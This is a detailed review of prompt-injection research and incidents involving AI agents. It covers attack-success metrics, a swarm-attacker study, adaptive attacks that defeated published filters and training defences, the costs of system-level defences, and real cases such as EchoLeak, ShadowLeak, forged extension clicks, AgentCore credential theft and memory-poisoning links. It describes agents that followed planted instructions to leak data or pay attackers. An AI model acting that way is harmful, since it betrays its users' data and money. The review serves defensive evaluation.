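Progress between generations is easier to see than any effect of size within a generation, but it can't be credited to capability alone. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was OpenAI's most capable release at the time, but it had also undergone further adversarial training of the GPT-Red kind, to which OpenAI attributes its low rate.

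### Weak models that fail the attacker

Part of the confusion comes from what these tests count. To hijack an agent, an attacker has to get the model to follow the planted instruction, and the model then has to carry it out correctly. If *f* is the chance that it follows the instruction and *e* the chance that it then executes it, the measured success rate is

*s* = *f* × *e*

A model that tries to follow 40% of planted instructions but completes only half of those scores 20%. A model that tries to follow 20% and completes them all gets the same score, even though it is deceived half as often.

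A model can have a low attack success rate because it isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. *I-HITL* reports that some of the open models tried to do what the attacker wanted and failed, especially in the account takeover, which took more steps. Reflection AI warns that Nemotron 3 Ultra's low rate partly reflects how few tasks it completes even when nobody is attacking it. GPT-5-Nano's good result in *INFUSE* could have the same explanation, but the published rates aren't enough to tell. The test setup can also lower the rate. *INFUSE* reports a rate of only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but says this should not be read as robustness, because a spending limit cut the model's runs short.

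A more capable model can therefore have a higher measured rate even if it is no easier to deceive. The victim still faces more risk, because an agent that reliably completes long tasks will also complete them for an attacker.

### What happens when the attacker improves

None of these comparisons varies the attacker's capability on its own, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) does. In this study, groups of AI agents attacked seven models in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. The study changed the model that ran the attack and kept the defenders and scenarios the same. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt.

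| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
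| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three Flash attackers in every scenario. When the attacker was also Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after the full budget. The three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios by the end.

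The pairings in which a model attacked a copy of itself come closest to showing what happens when attack and defence improve together. Resistance in these pairings was 17% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. Defence has therefore improved faster than attack in this family so far, although most of the gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and differences of a few points may be chance.

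An unchanged agent can become much easier to hijack when attackers upgrade to newer models. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attacks by models of its own generation in 82% of scenarios, but it resisted attacks by Argon in only 31%.

A larger budget of attempts would probably have lowered the figure below 66%, because Argon was succeeding faster as it went on. It beat its copy in 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts, and in 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170. Experience also helped the attacker. In a separate experiment, Argon began with no record of past successes. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted it in 35% of scenarios when the record stayed empty, and in 5% when Argon could add each success and draw on it in later scenarios.

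### How to read the DeepMind results

The attackers' goals were harmless and had nothing to do with the user's task. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent log particular blood-pressure and heart-rate readings. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model sticks to the user's instructions even when the attacker's request doesn't look like a theft or a scam. Models would probably resist more often if the goal were to steal a password, so the table doesn't estimate how often an attacker could do serious harm.

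The failures still matter even though the goals were harmless. Kurakin and colleagues point out that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine jobs, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. The scoring also favoured the defender, because an agent counted as resisting unless it called the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

The researchers also turned off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models. The table therefore compares the models alone, and an agent in a finished product should resist attacks better. In another test, they left the defences on, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios (7.5%) within 25 attempts. In the main test, the same attacker beat the same model in about 89% of scenarios. The whole gap can't be attributed to the defences, because the second test also used malicious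 goals, different scenarios and far fewer attempts.

A rule enforced outside the model could easily stop these particular attacks. Booking a tutor never requires a health tool, so software that allowed only the tools needed for the user's request could block the call even if the attacker had completely deceived the model. But real attackers can choose goals closer to the user's task, as attackers in the public competitions had to.

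When Reflection AI tested the same three open-weight models on two sets of tasks, its one fixed attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases. The goals and software differed from DeepMind's, but the contrast shows that a near-perfect score against a known attack is little evidence that a model can resist an attacker who revises the attack. Similarly, Kurakin and colleagues report that known attacks from the public competitions now work on DeepMind's own recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time.

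The results also show that models that are good at attacking are not necessarily good at resisting attacks. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were at least as effective as Gemini 3.8 Flash at attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash. But they resisted attacks from Gemini 3.8 Flash in 7% of scenarios, while Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a copy of itself in 73%. This tenfold gap between models of broadly similar ability at a demanding task is some of the best evidence that resistance comes largely from how a developer trains a model. The study included no Claude or GPT models.

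Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models better at hacking in general are also better at prompt injection. Argon scored 87.4% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, while the four other attackers scored between 22% and 54%. The pattern depends heavily on Argon, though. GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on ExploitBench but was no better at hijacking agents.

Criminals may not be able to use the strongest attacker in the study, Argon, because the researchers ran it without its safety filters. An ordinary customer can't do that, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without restrictions. Of three open-weight attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each hijacked Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never did. The same three hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 85% to 91% of scenarios. So the best models are currently well protected against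 the attackers that criminals can most easily run, while older or cheaper models may have almost no protection. The best models' protection will weaken if open models become as capable as Argon is now while agents still run on Argon.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

DeepMind's study isolates the effect of the attacker's capability well, because each row of the table shows the same defender against different attackers. It can't explain why some defenders resist more attacks than others. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the weakest attacker in 79% of scenarios and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 17%, and the reason could be greater capability, better security training or both.

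To find out, a developer could take four models from the same family that differ mainly in size, and give copies of each one no security training, a moderate amount or a large amount. That makes twelve defenders. Four attackers of increasing capability would then attack each of them, with the same scenarios, tools and number of attempts, and would adapt their attacks to each defender separately. Of the 48 pairings,

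- those that differ only in the defender's size would show the effect of capability;
- those that differ only in the amount of training would show the effect of training;
- those that differ only in the attacker would show what attackers gain from better models.

The design would also show whether the same training protects a large model more than a small one. If it does, capability could matter a lot even though it gives little protection on its own, which would fit the results for the three Claude 4.5 models in the second public competition.

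The researchers would have to record whether each model started to follow the planted instruction as well as whether it finished. Otherwise, small models that tried to follow it but weren't capable enough to finish would be counted as resistant. They would need to test both harmless and harmful planted goals, to see how much of the resistance comes from recognising danger. Neither the defenders nor the attackers should have trained on the test scenarios.

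Only a large developer could run this experiment on leading models, since nobody else can retrain them. Academic researchers could run a smaller version on open-weight models with a published method such as SecAlign, though the results might not hold for more capable models.

The optimistic forecast would have support if larger models resisted attacks better without extra training, and if this improvement outweighed what attackers gain from the same increase in capability. Even then, an attacker might use a better model than the agent does. A company pays for its model every time the agent reads an email, so it has a reason to choose a cheap one. An attacker pays for the best model only while writing the attack, and can then send the same text to thousands of inboxes.

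## Do defences hold against attackers who adapt, and what do they cost?

Many tests of published defences don't show whether the defence would stop an attacker who can revise a text before sending it. Suppose a filter blocks all 100 attacks on a list because each contains the same odd phrase. The attack success rate is 0%, and it would still be 0% if the list had 10,000 attacks with that phrase. But an attacker who drops the phrase may get through on the first attempt.

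Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the chance that text *a* hijacks an agent with defence *D*. A test on a fixed list *A* measures the average of *s*(*a*, *D*) over the list, but an attacker who adapts gets close to

max *s*(*a*, *D*)

over all the texts they can afford to try. The average can be near zero while the maximum is near one. A longer list helps only if it includes the kinds of text that this particular defence misses. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, point to a precedent in image recognition, where researchers in 2020 broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them.

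### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Many published rates come from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email and files, a bank account, travel bookings and a Slack workspace. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain how it works in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Each case pairs an honest user's task, such as summarising unread email for a team leader, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the email was sent or the money was moved.

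The version that *SecOPD* (2026) used has 949 such pairs and measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so during one, and how often the attacker succeeds. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score on the last measure, so that measure means little without the other two.

AgentDojo's standard attack is a single template with the attacker's goal filled in. By late 2025 it almost never worked on several leading models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that it never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, and Ma and colleagues measured a 0.3% success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5. The template had been public for over a year, and these models had probably learned to ignore text like it. It still succeeded 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

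A benchmark can't show whether a defence stops attacks if those attacks already fail against an undefended agent. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), no attack succeeded on a selection of AgentDojo's original cases, even without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 17.5% of the time. *AgentDyn* (2026), a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, has the same problem. The paper describes its attacks as relatively weak against the latest models and presents the benchmark mainly as a test of usefulness.

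An attack success rate of zero may also have nothing to do with security. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every attack under its default instructions, partly because it often put off payments when details were missing. Other flaws in tests make agents look worse than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the attacker's text sometimes replaces information the user's task needs, such as the contents of a bill. The agent then can't complete the task even if it ignores the attack.

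### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, to stop jailbreaks. They fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences mark outside text, repeat the user's request or add protective instructions. Spotlighting and "prompt sandwiching" had rates as low as 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% against adaptive ones. RPO's rate reached 98%.
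- Training defences teach the model to resist. Meta's version of SecAlign went from 2% to 96%, and attacks on StruQ and Circuit Breakers succeeded every time.
- Filters look for suspicious text. Attacks beat Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and PIGuard 71% of the time.
- Secret checks rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Attacks on MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Attackers could redirect a model protected by Data Sentinel about as well as one with no protection.

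The team assumed that an attacker may know the defence's design and have plenty of computing power. Its automated search on AgentDojo could try up to 800 texts in each scenario, and when attacking a filter it had access to the filter's confidence score. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one.

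The AgentDojo rates are per scenario, and single attempts succeeded far less often. In one competition challenge, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Results also depend on the underlying model. The search succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, compared with 47% when the model used spotlighting and 49% when it used PIGuard. These defences reduced the risk, but by far less than their original results suggested.

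Despite these results, training on stronger attacks may still work. The three training defences had learned from fixed or fairly weak attacks, and Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated strong attacks during training. *SecPO* (2026) applied this approach to a small Llama model and tested it with a type of adaptive attack that the model had not trained on. With up to 800 tries, the attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against the earlier SecAlign method and 12.3% against the new one, with little change in usefulness. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red follows the same principle on a much larger scale.

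### An attacker with fewer advantages

AutoDojo tests defences against a more ordinary attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place or what the user will ask for. The attacker learns only how many times each attack text worked, and revises the texts over six rounds. Ma and colleagues used this method to raise the success rate against PIGuard, a filter, from 0.0% to 28.0% when it was protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. The same method succeeded only 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. An attacker with modest resources can therefore get past a filter protecting a weak model, yet achieve little against a well-trained model without one.

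Attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. With the PIGuard filter on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the whole action, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. A forged bill can name the attacker's account without containing a command for the filter to detect. The 54.2% figure comes from only four user tasks, but the undefended agent showed the same pattern.

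### Defences outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because most of the chosen attacks were bound to fail against an agent whose plan is fixed before it reads any outside text. That was reasonable for that study, but it left these designs without an equally hard test. Five of the paper's fourteen authors had also worked on CaMeL, which is another reason to want an independent evaluation.

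In June 2026, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues took a first step in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They tested only one defence, Progent, which uses ordinary software to enforce a list of permitted actions. Progent protected Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo domains. The adaptive attack targeted the model that writes Progent's policy and can widen it as the agent works. The researchers ran everything three times.

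AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time. But in the workspace domain, no attack worked even on the undefended agent, so those cases can't be used to measure Progent's effect. Excluding them, the fixed attack succeeded about 39% of the time without Progent and 6% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded about 4% of the time.

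This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand a serious attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template, and they suspect that the changes meant to deceive the policy model also made the text less persuasive to the agent. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. But the result agrees with tests by Progent's creators, who reported rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% under several adaptive attacks.

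AutoDojo covers more designs. Across five models, its adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.0% and 1.8% of the time against CaMeL and between 0.5% and 7.7% against Progent. They succeeded somewhat more often against DRIFT, which has a model judge whether to allow departures from a plan. In separate tests on AgentDyn, Ma and colleagues, who designed ROPE, found that adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% when it protected Qwen3-235B. The rate against ROPE barely changed. These results fit the idea that adaptation helps most when a model makes the security decision. But four of AutoDojo's six creators also designed ROPE, so another team should repeat the comparison.

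### Did any attack break a guarantee?

No attack in these tests broke a formal guarantee. The successful attacks either did something the guarantee didn't cover or exploited a missing policy.

ROPE guarantees where certain values come from. Ma and colleagues traced all 51 fixed attacks that got past it and found that they caused harm in ways this guarantee doesn't cover. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a recipient the user had chosen. In the other seven, the user had let an outside document supply a sensitive value.

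According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case that CaMeL's designers had excluded from its protection. The other was a scoring error, because the agent had only quoted a hotel review containing the text that AgentDojo was checking for. In AutoDojo, all the successful attacks on CaMeL were in the travel domain, so some may also be scoring errors of this kind.

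Policies matter as much as the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* reran CaMeL without its policy checks on a task where the user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program to carry out whatever the file requested, so the attack succeeded even though the program ran as written. With policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues' attack on three connected agents fell outside what CaMeL guarantees for a single agent.

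An attack that falls outside a defence's guarantee harms the victim about as much as one that breaks it, but designers need to fix different things. A broken guarantee would mean an error in the proof, its assumptions or the code. The known failures fell outside the guarantees, and preventing them requires better policies, narrower requests or limits on content.

A buyer can't assume that a vendor's version of CaMeL will match the original's results. *INFUSE* adapted CaMeL and Progent to agents that work through a command line and tested each with five models. In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate without the defence. This result applies only to these adaptations.

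### What protection costs

The first seven rows of this table are AutoDojo results for GPT-4o-mini on the same 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. The rows marked † come from tests with other models, tasks or attackers, so their figures can't be compared with the first seven or with one another.

| Defence | Guarantee | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | User tasks completed |
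|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | None | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | None | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DRIFT | None overall, since a model judges departures from the plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Software enforces the policy, but a model writes and updates it | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | Values found only in text an attacker could write can't reach guarded arguments | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
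| CaMeL | Outside text can't add steps to the plan | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| † PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 0% | 71% | 39.2%, against 74.2% undefended |
| † Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | As above | 4.2% | 2.6% | 27.1% under fixed attack, against 45.2% undefended |
| † CaMeL, OpenAI's o3 | As above | None within its threat model | Not tested | 77% under attack, against 84% undefended |
| † CaMeL, newly generated cases | As above | 2.5% | Not tested | 27.5% |
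| † CaMeL, AgentDyn | As above | 0% | Not tested | 0% |

Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because AutoDojo reports only newly written attacks. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is more realistic. Small differences in usefulness may be due to chance. For example, Progent's 63.2% is only two tasks short of the undefended agent's score.

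CaMeL blocked every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only 39% as many tasks as it did undefended. That figure was 68% on GPT-5.4-mini and 92% on o3, though the o3 figure is based on results that Narisetty and colleagues quote from CaMeL's creators. Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. General ability isn't enough to prevent it, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of the tasks undefended but only 38.6% with CaMeL.

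Whether the protection is worth its cost depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, *V* the value of a completed task and *L* the loss from a hijacking. If a defence lowers the attack success rate from *s*₀ to *s*₁ and the completion rate from *u*₀ to *u*₁, it pays for itself when

*q*(*s*₀ − *s*₁)*L* > (*u*₀ − *u*₁)*V*

If one task in 1,000 is attacked, the GPT-4o-mini results against adaptive attacks imply that CaMeL is better than no defence when the loss from a hijacking exceeds about 770 times the value of a completed task. Progent already stops most of the attacks, so switching from Progent to CaMeL is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds about 4,800 times that value. A hijacking might do that much damage if the agent makes large bank transfers, but not if it sorts newsletters. The calculation leaves out computing costs and assumes that the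 only loss from a failed task is the value of completing it.

The losses are larger on tasks that need a change of plan. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks without a defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. With CaMeL, which needs detailed policies for each set of tools, no model completed any tasks in the benchmark's original tests. CaMeL had a perfect security score there only because it did nothing. The completion rate with ROPE on the same benchmark was 43.3% in the AutoDojo study but 36.7% in its designers' own study.

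The defence causes only some of these failures. Without any attack, agents protected by ROPE failed 215 of 411 tasks across two benchmarks, but ROPE had refused a tool call in only 96 of those 215. The undefended agent also failed 100 of the other 119. Most of the refusals resembled the unpaid electricity bill case described earlier.

Filters can also make agents less useful, because they delete useful text along with attacks. PIGuard cut the share of tasks DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. *PISmith* (2026) tested seven prompt and filter defences against an attacker trained to defeat them and found none that both resisted it and preserved usefulness. One of the seven, PromptArmor, had done much better in *The Devil is in the Context*, which used new attacks that were not adapted to it. In that test, the agent completed 90%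 of tasks and 7.5% of attacks succeeded.

### Computing and approvals

CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent, according to figures collected by Narisetty and colleagues. In their own experiment, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model wrote the policy and reconsidered it after tool calls. These token and call counts aren't comparable, since calls vary in length. MELON runs the agent's model a second time to check for injected actions. ROPE needs one extra call per task to set its rules, but when its designers used cheaper models instead of Claude Opus 4.8 for that call, the share of AgentDyn tasks completed fell from 36.7% to between 20.0% and 23.3%.

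Figures for how often a defence asks the user to approve something are harder to find. Narisetty and colleagues propose measuring this but report no figure. Leaving it out can distort both of the other scores. If a benchmark counts every request for approval as a failed task, the defence looks less useful than it is. If a simulated user approves everything, completion rates look better than they would with a careful user, and the test provides little evidence of whether a real user would catch an attack. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so a defence that often relies on approval may be both tiresome and insecure.

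### What would settle the dispute

The strongest published attacks have targeted defences based on prompts, training and filters, while designs with formal guarantees have mostly faced fixed or low-effort attacks. A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same number of tries against every defence. A government evaluator such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute should run it, because defence designers, model developers and security vendors all have a stake in the result. The designers could supply their code and policies, but only before they see the test tasks. Otherwise they could write policies that fit the test but work less well for real customers.

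The tasks should come from real office and programming work. Some should be fully specified, such as paying a stated amount to a stated account. Others should require the agent to take a value from a document, follow a colleague's instructions or repair a program after an unexpected error. Each design would protect the same recent, well-trained model. Testing that model without added protection would provide a baseline, showing how much of a low attack success rate came from the design and how much from the model's own training.

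Both people and automated attackers should test each defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Narisetty and colleagues recommend attacks that forge the apparent source of data, manipulate the user into approving an action, or leak information through the agent's behaviour. The most important attacks to test would use only actions the policy allows for harmful goals, since a policy strict enough to block them would also block legitimate work.

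The evaluator should report results after one, ten and several hundred attack attempts, along with the number of tasks completed, computing costs and the number of approval requests. Someone should then trace every successful attack to a broken guarantee, a bad policy or label, a human approval, or a harm that the design never claimed to prevent. If the designs with security guarantees resisted the attacks and still completed most of the open-ended tasks, companies would have good reason to pay for them. If they were secure only on tasks that users had fully specified, a well-trained model with narrow access might be the better choice for everything else.

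## What causes failures in deployed agents: model, platform or access?

Benchmarks and competitions measure attacks under conditions researchers choose. Flaws in real products are harder to compare, but they show which part failed in practice: the model, the platform (the harness and other software around the model), or the access the owner gave the agent. Security researchers found most of the publicly known flaws and reported them to the companies before publishing, and there are few confirmed victims.

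### Emails that made assistants leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee instructions that Copilot would follow when it retrieved the message. Copilot then put private data into a request that reached the attacker's server, without the employee having to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak. It brought an outsider's text into Copilot's context and used the employee's right to read company data.

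The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes three defences that failed. A classifier missed the injected instructions, and a filter meant to remove links from Copilot's replies missed one written in an unusual format. The third defence allowed connections only to approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch content from other sites, so it passed the data on.

The flaw entered the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the hosted service and reported no known attacks on customers, so the only demonstrated harm was in the researchers' tests.

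*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack in which a phishing email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but the fix closed only one route out and left the lethal trifecta in place. EchoLeak later achieved much the same result without a click.

ShadowLeak exploited this combination in ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that carried their contents to the attacker. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of a campaign against real users. But the request came from the service's own servers, so victims would have had little chance of noticing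 the theft through their browser or the monitoring software on a company's computers.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act in a user's accounts. In July 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a flaw that let another extension start some of Claude for Chrome's tasks. The other extension had to be able to run code on Anthropic's claude.ai website, where it could imitate a user's click. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had made the click.

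The boundary here was between two extensions in the same browser. The attacker could choose only from nine tasks that Anthropic had written, but three of them read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. The user had to approve the task by default, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran immediately. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 with approvals on and 9.6 with them off.

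The model received a task that Anthropic had written, and nothing in the wording could have revealed that someone had forged the click, so even perfect detection of injected text would have made no difference. Manifold reproduced the flaw with three different Claude models.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying weakness, but it had not shipped a fix by 14 July. The Hacker News inspected the current version of the extension and confirmed the flaw was still there. Manifold demonstrated the forged click, but no victims are known.

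LayerX, another security company, had found a broader version in the spring, which it called ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any code running on claude.ai, so another extension could give Claude any instructions. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to the nine tasks. This reduced attackers' options, but the extension still couldn't identify who was making a request. The problem isn't unique to Anthropic. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a vulnerability in Gemini Live in Chrome while studying what browser extensions can control.

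In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) presented the forged click and three other attacks published in July as examples of the same flaw. The comparison is useful at a general level because agents keep giving requests more authority than their sources deserve, but it can mislead someone choosing a defence. Further training against hidden instructions could have helped with EchoLeak but would not have helped with the forged click.

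### One agent's credentials, many agents' data

Access had a larger role in a case from October 2026. Researchers at the security company Zenity built a simple agent on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their agents. In an ordinary chat, they asked the agent to fetch its own temporary credentials and send them to an outside server. The agent did so, and the researchers then used the credentials from their own computer.

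*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the stolen credentials gave access to far more than one agent because Amazon's default role gave each agent permissions across all AgentCore resources in the same account and region. The researchers could download other agents' source code, read private conversations, call internal agents and obtain stored keys for other services. They could also plant instructions in other agents' memories, and those instructions would remain after the credentials expired.

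The attack first crossed the boundary between a member of the public and the company running the agent, then the boundaries between that agent and the others. Unlike in an indirect injection, the attacker was the agent's user. A model that ignored every instruction in emails and web pages could still have failed, because to stop the attack it would have had to refuse its user's request.

On 25 December 2025, Zenity reported that the credentials could be accessed, and on 12 January 2026 it reported the broad default role. Amazon made the credentials harder to reach in February, but when Zenity checked again on 22 June, the role's permissions had not changed. By 29 September, Amazon had removed the default role's permissions to call other agents, read private conversations and retrieve stored secrets. Even before these changes, a company that had written a narrow role for each agent would have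 confined the damage to one agent.

Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented behavior". The dispute is partly about who is responsible for choosing safe permissions, but defaults matter because many customers keep them. Unit 42 independently found that a starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with broad privileges across a customer's account, and named the problem "Agent God Mode". Both teams demonstrated what an attacker could do, but neither reported a theft from a customer.

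Narrow roles would not have removed every risk on this platform, because Amazon's own code also had flaws. A separate report, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), described vulnerabilities in AgentCore's software development kit that could let attackers run commands inside an agent's sandbox and reach its credentials.

### When the tool's supplier writes the instructions

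In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning instructions aimed at AI agents. The developer's agent had been making ordinary queries for about an hour when some started to fail. Instead of the usual answer, the service sent a long block of English text requesting information about the user and the computer. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the service requested the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's instructions and permitted tools, among other information.

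The trust boundary was between the user and the tool's supplier. The developer checked the connection and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, which suggested that nobody had tampered with the tool or intercepted the traffic. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending them.

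The developer supplied none of the requested data, and there is no evidence that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any. It blamed a high rate of requests, which does not explain why the developer could trigger the response with a single request.

Directories of vetted tools would have helped little, since the tool was official and its supplier was a large, identifiable company. Checking a fingerprint of the approved tool description would not have caught the problem either, because the text arrived in a result rather than in the description. The harness would have had to stop a tool's reply from authorising the disclosure of unrelated local data.

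An outright malicious supplier could do the same thing more quietly. In Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, researchers connected a malicious MCP server to agents on AgentCore. One tool's description made an agent call that tool at the end of every interaction, sending the user's request and the agent's answer to the attacker. One of their examples was a finance chief's personal assistant. This was a demonstration, but outsiders have also tampered with a real product. Zenity Labs traced a July 2025 prompt injection case involving Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, to a rogue code change on GitHub.

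### Companies that plant favourable memories

Some of the clearest evidence of prompt injection in everyday use comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the user's AI assistant with a pre-filled prompt. The prompt asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company behind the site as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

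Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One of the businesses sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons was already available, promoted as a way to make a company more visible in AI answers.

The prompts targeted several assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude. Microsoft said it had added protections to Copilot and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. Microsoft did not measure how many users clicked, how many assistants stored the memory, or whether anyone received worse advice. Its examples of people losing money or getting biased news were hypothetical.

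The text passed from a website into the assistant's memory through the user's own input box. If the harness therefore labels a company's text as the user's, an instruction hierarchy could make matters worse. The simplest fix is for the platform to show the prompt, wait for the user to send it, and ask separately before saving anything to memory.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Criminals have tried injection too. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two live campaigns. In one, the attacker created fake documentation pages for a programming library and designed them to rank highly in searches, so that a coding agent looking for help might find them. Text hidden from human readers told the agent to buy a $3 licence, by card or in cryptocurrency, to fix an error.

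Zscaler, a security company, built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tested it with 26 models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money, and the agent had no spending limit. A limit might not have stopped the payments. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. A rule against paying new recipients without approval would have been more useful.

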